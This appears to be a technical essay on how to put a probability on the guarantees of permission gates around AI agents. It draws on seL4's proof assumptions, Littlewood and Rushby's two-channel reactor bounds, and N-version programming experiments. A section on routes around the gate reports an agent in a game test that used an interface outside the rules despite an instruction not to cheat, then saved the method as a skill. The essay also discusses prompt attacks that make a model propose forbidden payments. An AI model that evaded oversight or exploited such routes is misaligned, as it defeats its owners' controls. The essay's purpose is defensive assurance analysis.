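seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. It could therefore keep an agent away from the gate's memory. The proof covers the kernel's C code and, for some types of processor, the binary code that the processor runs. On those processors, an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output, so users do not have to trust the compiler. seL4 lists what the proof still takes for granted:

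- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct.
- The hardware behaves as its model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- The developers have identified every condition that the kernel must meet for its own memory to behave normally. The machine-checked proof cannot confirm that they missed none.
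- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved. A faulty one could overwrite the kernel.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption, and the developers know that it is false, because the model leaves out leaks through timing.
- The logic behind the proof is consistent, and the proof assistant has checked this proof correctly.

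The developers consider the last assumption very unlikely to fail. They advise anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about the others.

A later bug supports this advice. The release notes for seL4 version 16.0.0 describe a fault on 32-bit ARM processors in which a cache maintenance request for memory no longer in use could crash the kernel. The fault also affected verified configurations, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance is correct. According to a post on the seL4 mailing list, another cache bug halts the kernel but has no other side effects. In that case, a gate that depended on the kernel would stall, and the forbidden action would not run.

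Other faults were in parts that the proof did not cover. The security fixes in version 13.0.0 of seL4 (2024) affected only unverified configurations or areas of the kernel. The developers found several of the faults fixed in version 16.0.0 while working on proofs for new configurations.

According to Heiser (2026), the proof currently covers seL4 only when it runs on a single processor core, and work on a version for several cores is in progress. Someone who ran a gate across all the cores of an ordinary server could not rely on the proof.

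Permission systems for agents are much further from this standard. Two of the proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, *f*-secure and FORGE, come with a formal analysis of the design, but even these two lack a proof of their enforcement code.

### Routes around the gate

Even a perfect gate on a perfect machine gives no guarantee if some actions can bypass it. A hardware example is seL4's assumption about devices that write directly to memory, since those writes do not pass through the kernel's checks.

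Commercial agents can have similar gaps. Michael and Roesner found that the chat mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT asked the user to approve every action that a permission policy covered. Agent mode gives the model a remote browser, for which they could not set any permissions. If a service has both a ChatGPT connection and an ordinary website, an action that needs approval through the connection may not need it through the browser.

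An agent can also find a route that its builders overlooked. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Prime Agent* that an agent being tested in a factory-building computer game found an interface outside the game's rules and used it despite an instruction not to cheat. It then saved the method as a reusable skill.

No gate failed in this case, because the instruction depended on the model's cooperation. The incident does show that an agent pursuing its goal can find and use an unguarded route without any attacker. Saving the method increases the risk, because an agent that found the route by luck can then use it on every later task. A single report can't show how often agents do this. Zabolotnii also discusses the incident and adds that it does not establish that a stricter set of gates would have prevented the bypass.

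Karten and colleagues recommend giving agents only the interfaces they need, checking the state of the environment independently, and being able to undo what an agent has saved. For the payments assistant, this could mean that only the gate holds the bank password and that a separate program compares the bank's statement with the gate's log every night. A payment that bypassed the gate would appear on the statement but not in the log, so the comparison would expose the second route, although only after the money had gone.

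## How to put a probability on a guarantee

A wrong rule, a parsing bug and a second route to the bank are all flaws that a gate either has or doesn't have. An assessor who wants a number for the guarantee can therefore use the gate's probability of imperfection, the chance that it has at least one flaw that could ever make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby's method, which came from a nuclear power station, shows how to combine this number with the failure rate of a second safeguard that nobody believes is flawless.

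### Two ways to shut down a reactor

Britain's Sizewell B power station has two systems that can shut down its reactor in an emergency. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software to work. It is simple enough that an engineer might claim its design has no faults.

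Either system can shut down the reactor alone, so the protection fails only if both fail on the same demand. When the plant was being assessed in the early 1990s, it was unclear how to combine a failure rate for one system and a claim that the backup was faultless into a single figure. Regulators might accept high confidence in that claim, but not certainty. Littlewood and Rushby, one of whom worked on the assessment, therefore gave the claim a probability of being true.

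They call a system perfect if it will never fail at its critical task, however many demands it faces. This definition excludes failures from worn or broken hardware, which engineers understand better and can add to the calculation separately.

### Deriving the bound

Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let $p_A$ be the chance that A fails on a randomly selected demand, and $p_B$ the chance that B is imperfect. If A works, the reactor shuts down. If B is perfect, the reactor also shuts down. The only dangerous case is the one in which A fails and B is imperfect, so

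$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails, B imperfect}) \times P(\text{A fails, B imperfect}).$$

The first factor is unknown. An imperfect B might still handle nearly every demand that A fails on. Littlewood and Rushby set this factor to 1, which assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This pessimistic assumption can make the estimate too high but not too low.

The second factor is a product. Once $p_A$ is known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere says nothing about whether A will fail on today's demand. Therefore

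$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this independence with two urns. The balls in the first urn are all the demands that could arise, and the black ones are the demands on which A fails. The balls in the second urn are all the programs that comparable teams could have written for B with the same methods, and the black ones are the flawed programs. Building B means drawing one ball from the second urn, which does not affect which demand is drawn from the first.

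The calculation is harder if both channels are fallible and each has only a failure rate. Writing $q_B$ for B's failure rate, the chance that both fail is

$$p_A \times q_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the chances that each channel fails on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If each channel fails once in a thousand demands, the product is one in a million. But if a tenth of A's failures fall on demands that also defeat B, the true figure is one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. An assessor would need to know the covariance, and measuring it directly is about as hard as measuring how often the whole system fails.

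Asking whether B is perfect avoids this problem because perfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next.

### Why a valid proof is not enough

Replacing "B is perfect" with "B has a valid proof of correctness" invalidates the derivation. The derivation requires that B never fail in the cases counted as safe, and a program with a valid proof can fail if the specification is wrong. For example, if the specification of the payment cap omits currencies, a program that meets it exactly will treat pounds and dollars as the same.

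Littlewood and Rushby therefore define perfection by what the critical requirements should have been, even if the documented requirements differ. A proof is then strong evidence that $p_B$ is small, but $p_B$ still includes doubts about the specification, the proof tools and the unproved parts of the channel.

Suppose an assessor gives a gate a 0.6 percent chance of a wrong rule, a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw in its code or a route around it, and a 0.1 percent chance that the hardware breaks an assumption of its design. The chance of at least one flaw is at most the sum, 1 percent, whether or not the flaws are independent. A new proof that halved the code risk would lower the total only to 0.85 percent. Once the code is good, the money may be better spent on checking the rules again.

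### Shared causes and claim limits

So far $p_A$ and $p_B$ have been known numbers. A real assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs may depend on each other. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the whole system was supposed to do, and so lose confidence in B too.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is a possible cause of failure that both channels share, such as a misunderstood requirement or a common sensor. They give it a probability of its own, $C$, and assume that if a shared cause exists, both channels fail on every demand. With $P_A$ and $P_B$ as the assessor's estimates for the case without a shared cause, the chance of failure on a randomly selected demand is at most

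$$C + (1-C) \times P_A \times P_B.$$

For a well-designed system they suggest $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$. This gives

$$10^{-5} + (1 - 10^{-5}) \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} \approx 2 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of it comes from the shared cause. If much better engineering reduced both $P_A$ and $P_B$ to $10^{-4}$, their product would fall a thousandfold, to $10^{-8}$, but the total would only halve.

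Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could justify a value of $C$ as low as $10^{-7}$ in some cases, but they choose $10^{-5}$ because of a custom in British safety assessment called a claim limit. Assessors commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ for any system, whatever the supporting analysis, because some doubt about the basic requirements always remains. For civil nuclear systems, the recommended limit for common-cause faults is $10^{-5}$. Keeping $C$ at the limit leaves enough margin to account for links between the assessor's beliefs.

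A claim limit can conflict with the reliability a system needs. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system at Sizewell B needed a failure probability of $10^{-7}$, and that a later British reactor design required $10^{-9}$. The total cannot be that low while $C$ stays at $10^{-5}$, whatever the values of $P_A$ and $P_B$.

One reading is that people should distrust such extreme claims. Littlewood and Rushby support this by noting that the A340 fuel emergency was essentially a common-cause failure. The other reading is that the method is too crude for these systems, because $C$ combines real shared causes with the assessor's uncertainty about them. Littlewood and Strigini reject any single limit for all software. A protection system with a few lines of code and no operating system can support a stronger claim than a national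 air traffic control network.

### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to avoid estimating how an assessor's beliefs depend on each other. Suppose the assessor is 95 percent confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and 95 percent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 percent. If both claims are true, the product of the two probabilities is below $10^{-7}$. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5 + 5 = 10 percent, however the two doubts are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 90 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-7}$.

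In general, if the doubts about the claims $P_A$ and $P_B$ are $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$, then

$$P(\text{system failure probability} < P_A \times P_B) > 1 - (\alpha_A + \alpha_B).$$

Littlewood and Rushby's summary of the rule is "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

Even if an assessor is 90 percent confident in a failure probability of $10^{-7}$, the chance that the next demand ends in failure could be much higher than one in ten million, because the remaining 10 percent allows for much higher failure probabilities. If the assessor can't rule out that A always fails and B is certainly flawed, the bound on the average failure probability is about 0.05, which is useless for a reactor.

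The bound is much lower if the assessor can set a ceiling on each probability. Suppose the assessor is certain that A fails on no more than one demand in a thousand and that B's probability of imperfection is no more than 10 percent. Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula then gives an average of at most about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, roughly ten thousand times lower than without the ceilings. Much of an assessment's value therefore comes from ruling out the worst cases, which is difficult for a channel that an attacker can influence.

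### The model as channel A and the gate as channel B

An agent with an authority gate has a similar structure. A forbidden payment goes out only if the model proposes it and the gate allows it. Channel A is the model's restraint, which comes from training and sometimes fails. Channel B is the gate, which may be perfect. $C$ covers causes that defeat both, such as a mistaken list of approved recipients that the owner gives to both.

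The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real agent. With Littlewood and Rushby's values, at most about one demand in 50,000 ends in a forbidden payment. The model's restraint contributes a factor of a thousand to the product, and the gate contributes a factor of a hundred.

Now suppose an attacker finds a text that makes the model propose the payment every time. $P_A$ rises from $10^{-3}$ to 1, and the bound becomes

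$$10^{-5} + (1 - 10^{-5}) \times 1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-2}.$$

The bound is now 500 times higher, and the model adds no protection. For an attacker who succeeds only some of the time, the bound lies between these two values. If each campaign in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 5 counts as one demand, $P_A$ is 0.02 and the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

The 1 percent figure means that one gate in a hundred has a flaw, not that one attack in a hundred succeeds. It is based on the pessimistic assumption that a flawed gate stops nothing. The other 99 gates stop every attack, even when the attacker fully controls the model. Without a gate, that attacker would succeed every time, so moving the failure from the model to the gate is a large gain even if there is a substantial chance that the gate is flawed.

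The product also relies on demands arriving independently of the gate's flaws. An attacker who has studied the gate can send the model only requests that the gate handles wrongly, and can try harder to persuade the model when there is a flaw to exploit. The two events are then no longer independent, and multiplying their probabilities could give too low a figure. The simpler bound $p_B$ still holds, because a perfect gate lets nothing through. For an agent that reads strangers' emails, it is safer to rely on $p_B$ alone and treat the model's restraint as extra protection. That estimate of $p_B$ must cover every request an attacker could construct, including those that ordinary customers would never send.

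### The cost of blocking by mistake

A gate can also fail by blocking a legitimate action. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this kind of failure for aircraft in which a complex channel performs all the operations and a simple monitor can only raise an alarm and take that channel out of service. This arrangement is closer to an agent and its gate than the reactor is, because the gate never pays a bill itself.

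Let $F_A$ be the rate at which the complex channel does something unsafe, $P_{B1}$ the chance that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss this, and $M_1$ the rate of failures from parts the two share. Then

$$\text{rate of missed failures} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}.$$

If a model proposed ten forbidden payments a year and $P_{B1}$ were 1 percent, the average would be at most 0.1 forbidden payments a year, plus those from shared causes.

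The complex channel does not help limit false alarms. Their rate is at most $M_2 + F_B \times P_{B2}$, where $P_{B2}$ is the chance of a flaw that could cause false alarms, $F_B$ is how often a monitor with such a flaw would raise them, and $M_2$ again covers shared parts. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that $P_{B1} = 10^{-3}$ already helps greatly against missed failures. But if a false alarm is dangerous, $P_{B2}$ may have to be as low as $10^{-6}$. Tests can relax this requirement by showing that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

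A modest probability of perfection is therefore enough for a gate that would only delay payments, but not for one that could stop an agent from freezing a stolen card.

### Random failures and fixed flaws over a million demands

Two safeguards can have the same probability of failure on demand and behave very differently over time. Suppose one fails at random on one demand in 10,000, independently each time. The other is a gate with a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw, and the flaw, if it exists, makes the gate fail on 1 percent of demands. The gate's probability of failure on a single demand is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4}$, the same as the first safeguard's. Over a million demands, the results are:

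| | Random failures | Possible fixed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of no failures | Practically zero | 99% |
| Usual number if there are any | 70 to 130 | About 10,000 |

If each failure costs 500 dollars, the first safeguard costs about 50,000 dollars, which the owner can budget for. The second safeguard, the gate, will probably cost nothing but has a 1 percent chance of costing 5 million dollars. A small company that would go bankrupt from a 5 million dollar loss might reasonably prefer the random failures. The gate is far better if even one failure is intolerable, for example because it would leak a password that protects everything else.

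Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that this difference is hidden if one calculates the chance of surviving $n$ demands by putting the average failure probability $p$ into $(1-p)^n$. The correct chance is the average of $(1-p)^n$ over the possible values of $p$. For 10,000 demands, putting in an average of $10^{-4}$ gives a 37 percent chance of no failure. This is correct for the random safeguard, but the gate's chance is at least 99 percent. Zhao and colleagues point out that the probability of perfection is a lower bound on the chance of surviving a period of any length.

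### Repair, copies and attackers

The comparison changes again if someone can repair the gate, because correcting a line of code can remove a flaw but not random failures. Suppose the million demands arrive over a thousand days, so a flawed gate fails about ten times a day. If the owner corrects the code at the end of the first day, the flaw causes about 10 failures instead of 10,000, and the average across all such gates falls from 100 to 0.1.

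This advantage depends on someone noticing. An omission in the rules raises no alarm, so it could last the whole thousand days.

Repairs also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed test failures in a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

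A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. Littlewood and Rushby therefore hold that if channel B fails during its final assessment, the engineers must give up the claim that it is perfect, replace it, and assess the new channel from the start. If an owner edits a gate's rules every week, evidence about last week's version only partly applies to this week's.

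Using copies of one gate concentrates the risk. Suppose a thousand companies each face a thousand of the million demands. If each company has its own gate with an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw, about ten companies will have flawed gates and suffer around ten failures each. If they all use the same gate, there is a 99 percent chance that none suffers any failure and a 1 percent chance that all thousand do. The expected total is 100 failures in both cases. An insurer could easily cover the separate gates but might not survive a claim from every customer at once. But it can be worth checking a single widely used gate much more thoroughly than any one company could afford, and one correction can repair every copy.

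An attacker who finds the flaw can use it in every later request. A flawed gate could then fail on nearly all of the million demands, and the average number of failures would rise from 100 to about 10,000. The chance of no failure would still be 99 percent, because the attacker's search doesn't affect whether the gate has a flaw.

A safeguard that failed at random would hold up better on average, since a million attempts would still produce only about 100 successes. But a language model's failures are not random in this way, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, often against every copy of the same model, which pushes the failure rate towards 1. An assessor may have grounds to put a 99 percent chance on there being no successful attack against a simple gate, but it is hard to see what evidence could support the same claim about a model.

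### Where a probability of imperfection could come from

All of this depends on the value of $p_B$. Littlewood and Rushby admitted in 2012 that nobody had experience assessing it. They considered values between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ credible for a simple channel with thorough verification, and used the most cautious value in their example.

A record of past successes is one possible source. Suppose a team has built $n$ gates and all of them turned out flawless. For someone who started with no opinion about the team, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next one is also flawless as

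$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After 8 successes this is 90 percent. Supporting a $p_B$ of 1 percent takes 98 flawless gates, and supporting $10^{-4}$ takes 9,998. The earlier gates must also resemble the new one, and we must know that they were flawless. Fonseca and colleagues found that this is hard to establish even with machine-checked proofs.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, although formal methods and experience with them had both improved. Such a record would help to estimate $p_B$ directly. They also pointed out that safety standards usually recommend practices for avoiding and removing faults, then treat compliance as evidence of a particular failure rate. Good practice is better evidence that there are no faults at all, and only weak evidence of how often a fault would cause trouble if there were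 one.

Some engineers reject numbers of this kind. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites guidance that does not recommend any method of predicting reliability from measurements such as defect detection rates, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini respect practitioners who would rather improve their methods than quantify the results, but reply that choosing between two sets of practices still requires a judgment about probability, namely which set is more likely to prevent accidents.

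A reviewer of the paper by Zhao and colleagues objected that an assessor who is unwilling to describe a full set of beliefs may be just as unwilling to state two or three points from it, since the legal consequences of a mistake are the same. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the task is still hard but thought their method made it much easier. An assessor who can't justify even those few points should decline to make the claim.

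### What testing can establish

Testing alone supports only modest claims. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the assessor brought no earlier opinion about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Critical aircraft systems are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. The requirement is not absurd, because it corresponds to about a 10 percent chance of one such failure among a thousand aircraft over 30 years.

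A gate is easier to test than an aircraft, because each demand is a short calculation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a gate fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 takes about 30,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure. Showing that it fails on fewer than one in 100 million takes about 300 million such tests, which a computer running a thousand a second can finish in three and a half days.

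Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that, with fast computers, the number of tests matters less than whether the testing equipment is right. A second program, called an oracle, usually decides whether each answer was correct. If the oracle also ignores currencies, the gate will pass all 300 million tests despite its flaw. The tests must also resemble real demands, and nobody can draw a random sample of what future attackers will try.

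A long run of tests without failures also can't show whether the gate is perfect or has a flaw too rare for the tests to reach. Zhao and colleagues therefore make a weaker claim. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its probability of failure per demand is at most $\varepsilon$, a number small enough that the channel will probably never fail during its life. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years needs an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-4}$ for a 99 percent chance of never failing. A payments gate that faces a million demands over its life would need about $10^{-8}$ for the same chance.

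If $p_B$ now stands for the chance that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le \varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A \times p_B.$$

The new first term allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the formula is the same as Littlewood and Rushby's.

The relaxed claim lets an assessor learn much more from tests. In one example, Zhao and colleagues take a process that produces a perfect program at least 90 percent of the time, and a program that fails more than about once in 730 demands at most 7.4 percent of the time. They set $\varepsilon$ at one in a million. In the worst case, the remaining doubt after a run of tests without failures is:

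| Tests without failure | Chance of not being perfect | Chance of not being quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 0.0001% |

Tests soon rule out the programs that fail often. About 2.6 percent of the original probability remains, and it could belong to programs whose failure rates are too small for any test to reveal, so the middle column stops falling. The right-hand column keeps falling because programs with such small failure rates count as quasi-perfect. The improvement becomes large only when the number of tests exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, here a million.

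Quasi-perfection is much less useful against an attacker. Its definition depends on how often ordinary requests trigger the flaw, and an attacker can choose the one request in 100 million that triggers it.

Later research has extended these worst-case methods to other kinds of evidence. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao) derives the lowest confidence that a given set of beliefs can justify when an assessor has grounds to think one system more reliable than another. This could apply when a new version of a gate replaces one with a long record.

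### Learning from blocked actions

In *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, Popov (2021) found that an assumption chosen for its caution can lead to the most optimistic conclusion possible. The assumption is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A fails on some demand and B handles it correctly, the assumption implies that B is perfect, because an imperfect B would have failed too. In Popov's example, an assessor begins with a 50 percent probability that B is perfect and sees A fail once in 5,000 tests while B works every time. The probability that B is perfect then rises to 100 percent.

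An agent's log would contain many such events. Each time the gate blocked a forbidden payment that the model had proposed, the same reasoning would lead us to conclude that the gate was perfect, even if it had the currency flaw and the request happened to be in dollars.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound still holds despite this criticism, because it uses the assumption only to replace an unknown factor with its highest possible value. An assessor goes wrong by treating the assumption as a fact about B and updating on it. To use evidence about the gate, the assessor needs a more realistic model, in which a flawed gate blocks some forbidden requests and misses others.

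If B fails instead while A works, no harm results, and a record that counts only harmful outcomes shows another success. Popov shows that an assessor with such a record would become more confident in the system, even though B is now certainly imperfect and no longer lowers the bound. For an agent, this happens when the gate would have allowed a forbidden payment but the model did not propose it. The payment log contains no trace of this, so an owner can discover it only by testing the gate separately, with forbidden requests that don't have to come from the model.

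## Why separately built software fails on the same inputs

An owner who suspects a hidden flaw in the payment gate could hire another team to write a second gate from the same policy, and release a transfer only if both gates allow it. If the gates failed independently, the owner could multiply their failure rates to find how often both would fail together. Software engineers have worked with this idea since the 1970s, and several experiments have tested whether separately written programs do fail independently.

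The engineers call it N-version programming. Several teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other. The programs run on the same inputs, and a voter picks the answer that most of them give. Identical copies of one program would help much less, because they would all contain the same design faults. If three programs fail independently, each with probability $p$, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

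$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3,$$

or about three in a million when $p$ is one in a thousand.

Some supporters hoped that the vote would replace much of the testing of each program. One suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported that systems on which lives depended also used the method. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. Swedish State Railways ran two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

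### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test whether separately written programs fail together more often than chance would predict. Earlier experiments had found shared faults but could not answer that question. The two researchers asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program. It read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile based on 15 conditions. Most of the conditions were geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

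The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million test cases. Each input required 241 yes-or-no results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

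The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent of the total.

To calculate how many joint failures chance would produce, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of program $i$. If the programs fail independently, the chances that none fails and that exactly one fails on a given input are

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i \frac{P_0\,p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

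The chance that two or more fail is then $1 - P_0 - P_1$. With the measured failure rates, this gives about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. The researchers counted 1,255. Their test statistic,

$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}},$$

measures the gap between the observed count $K$ and the prediction $nP$ in standard deviations. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level, and the result was 100.51.

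More than half of the joint failures involved at least three programs, and eight programs failed on each of two inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so about 0.3 shared failures would be expected if the two programs failed independently.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A common method is to compute the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

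Knight and Leveson suggested that programs shared faults because some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everyone. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch the faults peculiar to one program, so the faults that remain are more often shared. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier team ran into ambiguities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that had several faults in common with the others.

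### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections one by one.

The main objection was to how the students had worked. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and argued that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27 percent. They conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult, which would make the comparison unfair.

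The critics also had a contrary result from a later UCLA team, which wrote six programs in six languages and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance. But different faults can also make programs fail on the same inputs. This happened in the 1986 programs with faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code. The UCLA team had not tested for independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

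Another objection was that it shouldn't count as a failure when two of three programs are wrong in different ways, because no majority forms and the system can at least detect that something has gone wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has still failed if it gives no answer when someone needs one. The objection has little force for an authority gate anyway, because the only answers are allow and deny, so two gates that are both wrong about a request always agree.

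The best evidence in the dispute came from a NASA project that produced 20 programs at four universities, with methods close to those of the UCLA team. According to Knight and Leveson, the project's analysis, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, again rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently, and one of the critics was a member of the group. The original conclusion was only that this assumption did not hold for the problem studied, and none of the critics' experiments had tested the assumption. The critics were right, however, that short programs by students are poor evidence about industrial software.

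### How uneven difficulty produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separately written programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams work in complete isolation.

Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write from one specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that fail on input $x$, which we can call the difficulty of that input. Isolated teams amount to separate random draws from this collection, so two programs both fail on a given input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. In use, however, the inputs vary. Averaged over a random input $X$, the chance that both fail is

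$$E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

The squared average is the prediction if failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. The prediction is therefore too low whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each program fails on a tenth of these, and that no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand, and independence predicts that two programs will fail together on

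$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 10^{-6}$$

of the inputs. But both programs face the same input. With probability 0.01 it is hard, and then each fails with probability 0.1, so the true rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}.$$

An input that makes one program fail is a hard one, so the chance that the other program also fails on it rises from one in a thousand to one in ten. The two programs therefore fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

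When hard inputs are rarer, joint failures are rarer too, but the assumption of independence underestimates them by more. In examples of this kind, the prediction is too low by a factor of one over the share of hard inputs. If only one input in 10,000 were hard, joint failures would occur 10,000 times as often as independence predicts. A payment gate may well be like this, because nearly every forbidden request is a plain transfer above the cap, which any competent team will block, and only a few are awkward, such as a transfer in a foreign currency one second before midnight.

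In the original example, a vote of three programs fails on 2.8 percent of the hard inputs, or 0.028 percent of all inputs. That is less than a third of one program's failure rate, but about 93 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently. In an example by Eckhardt and Lee, it took 17 programs to push the failure rate below one in a billion, when five would have been enough if failures were independent. They assumed the difficulties of the inputs in that example because nobody had measured any.

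Adding programs can even make a majority vote less accurate. If 60 percent of teams get a certain input wrong, a vote of three gets it wrong 64.8 percent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 percent as the number of programs grows. When every gate must allow an action, however, adding a gate cannot let more forbidden actions through, though it can block more legitimate ones.

The theory describes averages over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written, so two particular programs may have no failures in common. It also gives no practical way to predict the joint failure rate of a new system, because measuring $\theta(x)$ would take many programs written from the same specification.

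### When different methods find different inputs hard

In that theory, all the teams draw their programs from one collection. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams required to use different methods, such as different languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficult inputs. The joint failure rate is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance between an input's difficulty for one method and its difficulty for the other. This is the covariance that makes a two-channel system hard to assess. It is zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and unlike a variance, it can be negative. That happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than if they failed independently.

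The effect is large even in the simple example. Suppose that each method finds 1 percent of inputs hard and fails on a tenth of those, but that the two sets of hard inputs can differ:

| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the same inputs) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as often |
| 0.1% (a tenth of the hard inputs) | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times as often |
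| 0.01% (the overlap expected by chance) | 1 in a million | The same |
| None | Never | Better |

Even if nine-tenths of the hard inputs differ, the programs still fail together ten times as often as independence predicts.

It is hard to know in advance which development methods will produce software that fails on different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that aircraft makers disagreed about whether to use separately built programs. Airbus ran different programs side by side in the A320, A330 and A340, although its safety case did not rely on the differences between them. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have limited conversations between software engineers and systems engineers, which are an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Separating teams can therefore reduce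 one kind of shared error but make shared mistakes in the requirements more likely.

### Programs written by AI agents

Hiring many teams is expensive, but an AI coding agent can write another version of a small program at little cost. The method is also easy to vary by changing the model, the programming language or the software that runs the agent.

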